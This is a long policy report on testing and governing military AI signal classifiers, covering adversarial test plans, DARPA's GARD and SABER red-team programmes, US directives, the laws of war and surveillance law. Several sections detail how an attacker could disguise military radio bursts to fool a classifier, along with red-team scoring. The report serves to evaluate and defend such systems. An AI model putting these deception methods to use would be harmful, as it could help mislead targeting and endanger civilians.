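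Faster targeting can also raise the total number of mistakes even if the error rate falls. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that identifies 100 targets a year with software that produces 50 a day. He is concerned that so many lawful targets would lead to far more destruction, but his figures also illustrate the effect of volume on errors. If people misidentified 2% of their targets, they would make two mistakes a year, while software with a 1% error rate would make about 180.

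A fair test would compare trained crews working by hand, trained crews using the software, and the software alone, all with the same recordings of known emitters and the same deadlines. The recordings would include ordinary signals, signals from simple decoys, and signals disguised by a separate team that knew the software. The researchers would count missed threats, false alarms and mistaken identities separately, both per emitter and per day, and would treat a correct answer that came too late as a miss. They would also have to decide how serious each kind of mistake is before seeing the results. Reliably telling a 2% rate of mistaken identity from a 1% rate would take about 2,300 emitters in each group.

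## Testing and approving systems before they are fielded

An official has to approve a signal classifier before a force issues it to units. The official needs to know how the classifier performs on emitters it never trained on, under jamming, and against an enemy trying to deceive it, and whether those results will hold after the next retraining. Developers usually offer a single accuracy figure, which doesn't measure any of these things.

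### What average accuracy hides

Suppose testers try a classifier on 10,000 bursts and get these results:

| Condition | Bursts | Labelled correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar emitters, ordinary reception | 9,000 | 8,820 | 98% |
| Jamming | 800 | 560 | 70% |
| Unfamiliar emitters | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Deliberately disguised signals | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| All bursts | 10,000 | 9,415 | 94% |

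If the classifier had misclassified every disguised burst, the average would have dropped by only 0.05 percentage points. The average also depends on the mix of signals, which changes in war. If 40% of bursts were familiar, 40% jammed, 10% unfamiliar and 10% disguised, the same classifier would score about 70%.

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes between the threat of adversarial attacks and the risks of the operating environment. Each needs its own test. To test a classifier on unfamiliar emitters, testers have to withhold whole types of emitter, because a random split of recordings puts the same types in both the training and test data. With 40 radar types, for example, testers might give developers 32 and keep eight. The correct answer for those eight is "unknown". Testers should also count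 how often the classifier answers "unknown" for the other 32, since a classifier that always gave that answer would otherwise get a perfect score.

To test a system against jamming, testers can raise the jammer's power in small steps and record the level at which the system stops labelling signals correctly. They should also record how it fails, because a receiver that reports "unknown" under heavy jamming is safer than one that gives wrong labels with high confidence.

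Even separate scores for each condition may not predict how useful a system will be. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, warns that a module's scores on technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. For example, a more accurate classifier that needs three more seconds of signal could give an aircrew less time to escape.

### A test plan with a stated attacker

A claim that a receiver "resists deception" means little unless it specifies the attacker. The table sketches a plan for a receiver like the one on the hill. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real plan would base them on intelligence about the enemy.

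| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Good recordings of its own radios and a rough idea of the network's design, but no copy of the model |
| Attacker's equipment and time | One vehicle radio, no clock shared with the receiver, three weeks to prepare |
| Limits on the signal | Perturbation at least 10 dB below the signal; the attacker's own headquarters must still read the message |
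| Attacker's aim | A military burst that the receiver labels as a civilian data link |
| Setting | Outdoors at 1, 3 and 10 kilometres, with ordinary traffic in the band |
| Failure threshold | The disguise works on more than 10% of bursts |
| If the receiver fails | Analysts may use its labels as a guide, but the labels may not trigger jamming |

Another trial should assume that the enemy has captured a receiver. Testers should set the pass threshold and the consequence of failure before they see any results, because programme managers may be tempted to relax them after a disappointing result.

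The threshold determines the number of trials. To show with 95% confidence that the disguise works no more than 10% of the time, testers need 29 trials in which it never works. They need 46 trials if they allow one success and 61 if they allow two. These figures assume independent trials. A thousand bursts sent from one spot with the same perturbation are closer to one trial than to a thousand, so the attackers should change the radio, place, day and waveform between trials.

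Averaging over different attacks also understates the danger. Suppose three perturbations each fool the receiver on a different 20% of bursts. The average success rate is 20%, but an enemy who could tell which perturbation suited each burst would succeed on 60% of them. A cautious tester counts a burst as vulnerable if any permitted attack works on it.

The power limit is the weakest assumption in such a plan, because an enemy may exceed it. After the receiver passes at 10 dB, the testers should keep strengthening the perturbation until the receiver fails, so that the approving official knows the margin as well as the result. A receiver that fails at 9 dB deserves less trust than one that doesn't fail until 3 dB, where the perturbation has half the signal's power and probably degrades the sender's own message.

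### GARD and SABER

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has run two programmes on this problem. It announced one, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), in 2019. According to DARPA (2019), existing defences protected only against specific, predefined attacks, and GARD would develop a new generation of defences.

GARD's main public outputs are tools for testing defences. Teams from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research released Armory, a testbed where researchers can try their defences against known attacks and vary the scenario. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside GARD and covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks, according to DARPA (2021). DARPA also lists APRICOT, a dataset for research on adversarial patches, which are visible patterns that mislead camera software.

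Such tools make experiments easier to repeat, which would have helped with several of the disputed results described earlier. But there is no known figure for how much GARD improved any military system's resistance to attack. Testing a signal classifier would also require the radio conditions set out in the plan above.

DARPA's later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests complete systems in the field. It is building an AI red team, a group that imitates an enemy to find weaknesses. DARPA's *SABER* page describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown", because researchers have mostly tested attacks under much cleaner conditions than those on a battlefield.

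Under DARPA's 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the red team in the exercises receives no passwords, model weights or preinstalled backdoors. It may attack any stage from the sensors to model retraining, using physical objects, adversarial AI, hacking or electronic warfare. It must cause its effect through the AI, so hacking directly into a vehicle's steering does not count.

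In one exercise the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the other it tries to make autonomous drones fail their missions. Each lasts nine months, with experiments in months one, three, six and nine. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to bidders, gives the formula for the red team's effectiveness:

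R = 1 ÷ (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C), where P = N ÷ B

B is the system's performance without an attack and N is its performance under attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to a common range, and the three weights θ add up to 1. If an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour, P is 0.5. R is higher when an attack does more damage, takes less time to produce or costs less. DARPA requires R to rise 20% above the first experiment's value by the third experiment and hopes for 40% by the fourth.

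R can improve without the attack becoming more harmful. With equal weights and P, T and C all at 0.5, R is 2. Cutting T and C to 0.28 raises R to about 2.8, which meets the 40% goal even though the vehicle is no slower. Bastian's slides also define N for the drone exercise as the mission failure rate. Under that definition, R falls as the attack improves, so N should presumably be the success rate under attack. An approving official would learn more from P alone, reported for an attacker with a stated amount of time and money.

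Neither SABER exercise tests a receiver that classifies other people's signals, though the ground vehicle may carry radar among its sensors. SABER's method could still be applied to signal intelligence, especially its denial of advance access and its inclusion of retraining.

The SABER programme is at an early stage, and no results appear to be public. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems in February 2026, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of preparation before the first exercise. If that period began with the February contract, the vehicle exercise would end in about March 2027.

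### What the test offices lack

Bastian, who manages SABER, told bidders that no organisation in the Department of Defense had proper guidelines to certify, accredit and employ AI red teams, and that the department had no testing ground for them and no adequate tools. His programme was meant to fill these gaps, so he had reason to stress them, but the department's own test office describes related shortages.

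That office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees tests of weapons under realistic conditions. It already pays for cyber red teams that imitate enemies in major exercises, according to an earlier DOT&E annual report. In *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, Bertuca (January 2025) reported that the Pentagon's testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for artificial intelligence and electronic warfare, among other fields.

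DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its March 2026 report, shows that much of this shortage concerns radio. Test ranges need more emitters, and more types of them, to reproduce the crowded spectrum of a modern war. They also need mobile receivers that record what each radar, radio and jammer transmitted, so that testers can check whether a classifier's labels were right. Recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated, and a classifier that did well against both could still fail against a third threat.

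DOT&E also wants cyber test teams with more expertise in machine learning and in systems that exchange data by radio, and plans to study the effects of recent staff cuts. Hiring alone may not be enough, because AI red teams and cyber red teams work mostly independently, with separate researchers and conferences, according to a review cited in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025). Testing a signal classifier also requires electronic warfare specialists, who can tell whether a waveform that works in software would still work after amplification and transmission across hilly terrain.

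Existing work on radio attacks may give a false impression of progress. DefenseScoop quotes a Pentagon spokesman on plans to expand red teams' ability to carry out cyberattacks delivered by radio. These attacks use a radio link to get into a computer, which a perturbation does not do. A receiver could therefore pass every test for radio-delivered cyberattacks and still fail a test for perturbations.

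### What US rules require

The most specific US requirement is in Department of Defense *Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers operational testing and live-fire testing, which examines whether a system survives attack and how lethal it is. Survivability and lethality tests of AI-enabled systems "must" include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction, while tests of the model on its own "may" include adversarial attacks.

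The manual also requires an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the training data and that developers never see. This set should contain unfamiliar signals and allow for erroneous ones. Testers must get access to the training data and technical specifications, and they should help write contracts that secure access to the model's design and learned parameters, which would let them run white-box tests.

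The manual does not specify an attacker, power limit or failure threshold. It leaves such details to each programme's test strategy, so a programme could comply by trying one weak perturbation. The manual's glossary also defines extraction as retrieving information from data with AI techniques, which describes an ordinary use of AI rather than the theft of a model. A tester who relied on that definition could fail to test for model theft, which the requirement is presumably meant to cover.

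The manual does not cover some of the systems described earlier. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as CNN2 does. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature, which probably exempts a jammer that learns from the results of its own transmissions and a language model that summarises intercepts. The manual applies to systems acquired through official channels, so it does not clearly cover a classifier that an intelligence unit writes for itself.

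The manual is binding within the department, though DOT&E can approve exceptions for the programmes it oversees. CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, explains that instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, while guidebooks explain how to do it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives this advice for tests during development. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists adversarial testing and continuous testing among its methods but does not require programmes to use them.

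These documents are changing. Jamison (2026) reports in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* that the department, under its new name, has issued a new manual on cyber tests during development. In the same month, DOT&E promised in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. The overhaul could keep, strengthen or drop the requirement for counter-AI tests.

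### When retraining outdates an approval

An approval applies to the version that testers examined. Suppose an old and a new version each label 1,900 of 2,000 test signals correctly. The new version may still have corrected 60 old mistakes and made 60 new ones. If all 60 new mistakes are among the 80 test signals from one missile radar, the new version misidentifies at least three-quarters of that radar's signals in the test.

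Testers should therefore compare the two versions signal by signal and report the changes for each emitter. They also need to design new perturbations, because the old ones may not work against the new network. A model retrained on the same data still needs testing, because training runs with identical inputs can produce different models, according to the 2024 manual.

The manual requires programmes to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. It also calls for early detection of changes in the incoming data, and for ways to return to an earlier version if a new one does not work as intended. Returning to an earlier version is only a temporary remedy, because that version may fail against the enemy's latest signals.

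A slow approval can make an update useless. If an enemy changes its waveforms every 30 days, and collecting recordings, retraining and approval together take 20 days, the new model fits the enemy's signals for ten days in every 30. Cutting the process to ten days doubles that to 20. If the process takes more than 30 days, each update arrives after the enemy has changed its waveforms again.

Agreeing on the tests in advance can save time. An update that changed only a few labels and passed automated checks could go out within a day, while a change to the network's design would need a full field trial. While an update is being tested, engineers could add a new waveform to the threat library. But faster retraining gives analysts less time to notice poisoned recordings, so someone still has to check where new training data came from.

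### Who may see the data and the model

The recordings that would make the best test set are often secret, because they reveal what a service can intercept. An outside researcher who uses the public RadioML dataset instead can test the method but not the fielded receiver. Cleared testers could run an outsider's attack software on the secret recordings and release only a summary. The public would have to trust the testers, but developers would no longer choose the tests for their own systems.

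Independent testers also need some of the service's rarest recordings. If analysts have 200 examples of a radar, holding back 60 for testing leaves only 140 for training. Even if the classifier then labels all 60 correctly, its true error rate could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. The test set also becomes less independent each time developers learn which signals the classifier got wrong and adjust the model, so testers need a supply of new recordings.

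Public access to test results can also be easily disrupted. POGO, a US watchdog group, reports that the Department of Defense removed links to DOT&E's annual reports, saying this was to strengthen operational security. The files stayed online, and POGO published its own links to them. The law requires DOT&E to produce an unclassified annual report. Such reports can help Congress check whether a programme did its tests, and they can do so without revealing which waveform defeated the receiver.

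Secrecy between a company and its customer creates a similar problem. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many academic test methods are inadequate for defence purchases because one organisation builds the system and another tests it. Testers cannot use a method that needs the model's gradients if they have no access to the model's internals. The company may reasonably fear that giving this access would leak its design to competitors, and it may sell the same model to several countries.

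A contract could put the model's files in a government laboratory for testing without giving the government the right to reuse them. It should also cover updates. If an army approves version 3.1 and the company replaces it with version 3.2 a week later, the approval no longer covers the software in use. The army needs the right to delay updates for retesting, even when the company recommends that every customer install them immediately.

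Allies may exchange the labels their receivers produce but not disclose the receivers' weaknesses. Suppose two allies bought the same classifier, and the same disguise leads both to report a signal as a civilian data link. An analyst may take the matching reports as confirmation. If each label carried the name and version of the model that produced it, the analyst could see that they came from the same classifier. An ally could also send a warning such as "do not rely on this model for data links" without explaining why.

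### Weaknesses that also work against the enemy

A red team sometimes finds a perturbation that fools both its own army's classifier and, in trials on captured equipment, the enemy's. This can easily happen if both sides use similar designs. The army can then repair its receivers, use the perturbation to hide its own radios, or try to do both.

It is difficult to repair a weakness in receivers while keeping it secret. If a repair goes out to thousands of receivers, the enemy may be able to identify the weakness by capturing one and comparing the versions. Telling the manufacturer could protect allies, but the information could also reach customers who might pass it on. An army that says nothing keeps its advantage only until the enemy finds the same weakness. If the enemy has a 20% chance of finding it each year, it has a 49% chance of finding it within three years, and could then use the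 perturbation against the unrepaired receivers.

Whether to keep a weakness secret depends on which side relies more on its classifiers. An army that mostly uses human analysts against a highly automated enemy gains more from secrecy than an army in the opposite position. Secrecy does the most harm when the approving official never hears of the weakness and allows a receiver to trigger jamming or warnings that the red team already knows how to prevent. The official needs to know which uses of the receiver are unsafe, but does not need to see the waveform that exploits the weakness.

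### Fast fielding or stricter gates

The case for fast fielding is that delay endangers troops. In his introduction to DOT&E's 2025 report, Carroll Quade, then performing the duties of its director, calls rapid fielding a top priority for the Secretary of War. He wants to greatly reduce or even eliminate the separation between company, developmental and operational tests, and to learn from early versions already in use. Faults found early are cheaper to fix, and crews do not have to wait years with older equipment. CNAS adds that test safety rules should reflect the different risks to human life from uncrewed systems, to make testing more efficient.

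Those who want stricter checks before fielding distrust the incentives behind this hurry. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a US think tank, told Responsible Statecraft that the military staff who test weapons "ultimately answer to the service" that wants them. He argues that service leaders gain from fielding weapons quickly and without scrutiny. POGO points to the M16 rifle, which failed in combat after troops received it without adequate testing. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian makes a related argument from inside the Pentagon, that troops deserve to know their AI is secure and can withstand an enemy.

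There is a strong case for fielding a system early to find ordinary faults. A classifier that fails in rain or confuses two common radars will do so repeatedly, and its users will notice and complain. They may not notice a successful deception, because the drop in daily alerts may be too small. Early use can therefore replace some reliability tests, but it cannot replace an attack by a red team, which knows which signals it disguised and can check whether the system missed them.

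How strict the gate is could therefore depend on how the label will be used. A force could give analysts a new classifier within weeks if the old threat library runs beside it and the screen marks the new labels as provisional. The same classifier should have to pass the trial with a stated attacker before it may start a jammer or nominate a target, and pass it again after each retraining that changes how it labels dangerous emitters.

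## Law, oversight and responsibility in use

An army can use a receiver that has passed every test and still break the law. The law of armed conflict governs attacks, including those based on a classifier's label. Surveillance law governs whose communications an intelligence service may collect, search and keep. Both can apply to the same intercept. For example, if a service records a commander's telephone call, surveillance law determines whether it may keep the recording, and the law of armed conflict determines whether an air force may bomb the building he called from.

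### What a label must prove before an attack

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but both accept distinction and precautions as binding customary law.

The principle of distinction allows an army to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Article 57, on precautions, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call the attack off if it turns out not to be. If they still doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one.

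None of these rules sets a required probability, but a 9% chance that an alert is real, as in the earlier example, clearly falls short of verification. Even if the second sensor confirmed each alert before a strike, more than a third of strikes would be mistakes.

What is feasible depends on the time available and on what the commander knows about the enemy. A commander who knows that the enemy is broadcasting false radar signals has good reason to look for evidence that does not come from radio.

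Correctly identifying a target is not enough to make an attack lawful, because the protocol also prohibits attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. A classifier that recognises a radar on a roof provides no information about the civilians living below.

### When a classifier becomes a means of warfare

Article 36 of the protocol obliges a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The protocol does not define "means of warfare". A narrow reading covers only equipment that causes harm, while a broader one also covers equipment that helps direct the harm, which could include an intelligence classifier.

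Whether a network needs a legal review can depend on how it is used. Few lawyers would call it a means of warfare if it sorts recordings for an archive, but it is plainly part of the weapon if a missile homes in on whatever it labels as a radar. Software that proposes targets for people to approve is harder to classify. A workable test is whether a wrong label could change what a weapon hits before anyone checks the label against other evidence. By that test, the software would need a review if officers approved its targets in seconds from the label alone.

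*Defining Autonomy*, from the US think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software "kill chain" as a weapon system in its own right. This would be hard to do because the chain may also contain maps, weather forecasts and message software, and few armed forces have enough lawyers to review every update to all of them. The duty to take precautions applies even if a state calls its software an intelligence tool.

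Legal reviews may also be quick. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the Pentagon's summary of a memorandum on counter-drone systems, which asks for legal reviews generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Ten days may be enough for a jammer whose effects are well understood, but it leaves little time to examine how a new classifier behaves when someone tries to deceive it, unless testers have already done that work.

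### Electronic attack and advice under Directive 3000.09

The main US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. With a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, identify and rank potential targets, but an operator selects them. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them before fielding.

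The directive does not name electronic attack. The table shows how its general terms would probably apply to four systems.

| System | Probable treatment under the 2023 text |
|---|---|
| Software that sorts intercepts and advises analysts | Outside the directive, unless it forms part of a weapon system |
| Classifier in a weapon that suggests targets for an operator to select | Semi-autonomous; needs realistic tests and a legal review, but no senior review |
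| Jammer that chooses and attacks radars itself | Exempt from senior review if it counts as non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Drone that finds and destroys any radar of a given type | Autonomous; normally needs senior review at both stages |

The jammer's treatment is the least certain. The exemption refers to a separate directive on non-lethal weapons, and a jammer may not count as one. The 2023 text also excludes unarmed platforms, so an official could argue that a drone carrying only a jammer falls outside it. Yet jamming can contribute to deaths, for example if it blinds a city's air defences just before a raid.

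The drone in the last row counts as autonomous because its operator has chosen only a type of target. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks is a "specific target group", but a model of tank is not. An operator who sends a drone to destroy any S-300 radar has therefore left the selection to the software. Russia and Ukraine both use the S-300, so the drone could hit a radar on its own side.

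The directive on autonomous weapons lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, and requires weapons that use AI to be resilient against adversarial attacks. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms or the expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review if there is an urgent military need. The directive imposes none of these requirements on software that only advises, although the same false signal could mislead it.

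These rules may soon change. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June known as NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. No updated text appears to be public. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could put US troops and allies at risk, and asked how the department would limit the danger if it shortened testing or reduced human judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

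NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be true, because the official was describing current practice rather than the possible future systems in the doctrine.

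### Who answers for a strike on a false signal

Suppose an enemy records the signal from one of its own air-defence radars and replays it from a small transmitter on an occupied apartment block. A classifier correctly identifies the waveform, an operator passes on the label, and a commander orders a strike that kills twelve residents.

The operator probably committed no war crime. The crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and someone who honestly believed the radar was real did not intend to attack civilians. An operator who skipped a required check, such as a second bearing, could still face military discipline.

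Courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to follow him. This protection weakens as evidence of deception builds up. A commander whose last three strikes hit playback transmitters would find a fourth such strike much harder to excuse. The commander's own decision to rely on the system's label matters more than the doctrine of command responsibility, which adds little here because it concerns crimes by subordinates and a program is not a subordinate.

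Victims would struggle to hold the developer liable, at least in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about. The last condition gives a company a reason to tell the government if it knows that deceptive signals can fool its system.

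The state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even if no individual committed a crime, but only if that conduct broke international law. Governments dispute whether a reasonable mistake can break it. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability. A state would have a weaker defence if its own red team had found the flaw that led to the mistake and kept it from the commander.

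The enemy may bear some responsibility too. Decoys and false signals are normally lawful ruses, and so is disguising a military burst as a different military signal. The law prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an opponent by deceiving them into believing that the law requires them to protect someone. A crew would commit perfidy if it broadcast a medical aircraft's identification signal to get close and open fire. The law is less settled on imitating a civilian data link merely to avoid notice. In the apartment-block example, the enemy probably breached its separate duty to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks.

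It is therefore possible that nobody would go to prison for the twelve deaths. Honest mistakes could also go unpunished before deep learning, but software makes them harder to reconstruct. An investigator would need the raw samples, the label and its score, the model version, and a record of what the operator and commander saw. Without the samples, nobody could tell whether an adversary had caused the classifier's error.

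### Limits on collecting and searching

Surveillance law was written largely for telephone and internet networks rather than battlefield radios. Listening to an enemy army's transmissions in war has long been accepted. The legal limits matter most when soldiers and civilians use the same networks.

In the United States, legal protection from interception depends heavily on a person's nationality and location. Intelligence agencies generally need a court order to target an American's communications. Much interception of foreigners abroad rests on Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, and needs no individual warrant. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies compel US communications companies to help them collect the messages of foreigners believed to be outside the country. Agencies also collect messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and can later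 search for those messages.

Section 702 expired in June 2026, after the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up a House bill to renew it until 2029. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that the House then failed to pass a short extension. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a newsletter that cites press reports, existing court orders let collection continue until 17 March 2027. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, but he wanted a renewal in case companies began to refuse to cooperate.

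The main dispute is over searches for Americans' messages. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical article in Homeland Security News Wire, says that an undisclosed ruling by the surveillance court faulted agencies for using filter tools to pick out these messages without logging the searches as queries. The FBI's director says that over 99% of the bureau's queries comply with the rules. If the critics are right, that figure omits the unlogged searches, but outsiders cannot check this while the ruling stays secret.

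British law relies more on approval before collection. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister may issue a warrant to intercept overseas communications in bulk only if a judicial commissioner, who is a senior judge, approves it. The warrant states the purposes for which analysts may examine the material. Analysts need a further warrant to pick out the content of messages from someone known to be in the British Islands, whatever their nationality. The intercepting agency must destroy its copies once it no longer has lawful grounds to keep them.

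In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted bulk interception in principle but required independent authorisation and safeguards at every stage. It found that Britain's earlier system lacked them. In 2023 the court held that people living abroad can also complain about interception carried out in Britain.

### Training a model on intercepts

These rules assume that an intelligence service can identify a recording, give its reason for holding it, and delete it. Each of these becomes harder when the service trains a model on its recordings, as Unit 8200 did with Palestinian conversations.

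An intelligence service may collect a call to find a weapons smuggler, then use it to teach a model a dialect, and later use that model for unrelated work. Whether that is a new purpose depends on how broadly the original warrant or procedure was worded. In 2024 Britain loosened its rules for bulk datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, partly to make training models easier, but the change was not meant for private calls.

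Retention rules are hard to apply to trained models because deleting a recording does not remove what a model has learned from it. A 2014 US law generally bars agencies from keeping communications collected without a court order or consent for more than five years. It has wide exceptions, including for foreign intelligence, encrypted messages and calls in which everyone is believed to be foreign. If a service trained a model on a million calls subject to the limit, collected evenly over five years, about 550 would reach the limit each day. If it retrained the model once a month without the expired calls, each call would still influence the model for about two weeks too long on average. The service would also have to withdraw older copies of the model from every device.

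Search rules have a similar gap. An officer who asks a language model about a named person may get an answer drawn from its training data, without opening the archive or creating a search record. The argument over filter tools could then recur and be harder to settle, since even an honest auditor might not know which calls had shaped the answer. Logging every question would at least show whom officers had asked about.

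In a November 2026 letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, more than two dozen advocacy groups made the broader argument that AI makes it cheaper to compile and analyse Americans' data at scale. Their argument is strongest for material that agencies already hold but have never had enough staff to read.

### The June 2026 orders and human checking

NSPM-11 prohibits national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. The prohibition adds no new limit, because unlawful surveillance was already prohibited. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the US privacy group EPIC says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights.

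NSPM-11 also rescinds a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its associated guidance, which presumably includes a framework that barred agencies from issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader. NSPM-11 contains no equivalent rule. It requires AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct it, but does not require anyone to check a translation or a label before acting on it. It also orders a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, either of which could contain such a rule.

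Another provision directs agencies to begin sharing data and models for common missions. This could spare several agencies from building the same speech recogniser, but it could also give staff access to what another agency learned from intercepts they were never allowed to search.

An executive order issued earlier in June mainly concerns AI with advanced hacking abilities. According to ExecutiveGov, it directs national security agencies to develop classified tests for such models, and developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access. It creates no licensing system. The House Republican Policy Committee's summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses a legal definition of national security systems that covers intelligence, cryptology, military command and equipment integral to weapons. Most military signal intelligence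 systems would therefore fall within it.

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, linked his August 2026 talks with AI companies to this testing scheme. His promise of human checking at the same event is a statement of intent rather than a published rule, and he did not say how much time or language training the checkers would have.

A congressional watchdog's survey gives some reason to be cautious about promises of oversight. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports answers from officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are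 too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage.

### The EU exclusion and the international talks

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company operates them. If a company sells the same transmitter identifier to an army and a police force, the army's use is exempt, but the police version must meet any duties the act imposes on it. Exempt systems remain subject to national law, human rights law and the law of armed conflict, but a European army does not benefit from the act's rules on data quality, records and human oversight unless it adopts them voluntarily.

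Talks on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva have produced no binding rules. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that a conference in November 2026 agreed to spend two more years on proposals, which could be binding or voluntary. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, but the forum works by consensus, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Countries also have no shared definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A treaty limited to weapons that select and attack targets might not cover software that only recommends targets.

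The REAIM process, a series of summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023, covers intelligence and decision support as well as weapons. This scope suits signal intelligence better than the narrower scope of the Geneva talks. However, the REAIM documents are voluntary, and a state that ignores their principles faces no penalty. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, but the United States and China did not.

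### Export controls on interception equipment

Governments have firmer rules on selling interception equipment abroad. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate lists of arms and dual-use goods that need an export licence. The lists include equipment for intercepting mobile phones, systems that monitor internet traffic across a network, and military electronic warfare equipment. Each country applies the lists through its own law. The lists can only be changed by consensus, so Russia's membership has made them difficult to update.

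Since 2021, the EU has required exporters to get a licence even for unlisted surveillance technology if the authorities tell them that it may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Exporters who become aware of such an intended use themselves must notify the authorities.

Export controls work better on receivers than on neural networks. Published research is generally exempt, so anyone can download the RadioML data and the design of CNN2, train the network and run it with an ordinary software-defined radio. The controls can still restrict sensitive antennas, specialised receivers and models trained on secret recordings, which are much harder to replace.

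### Suppliers that set their own limits

Companies can refuse uses that the law permits. In August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 stored recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In September Microsoft said its review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and it disabled some storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It said it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

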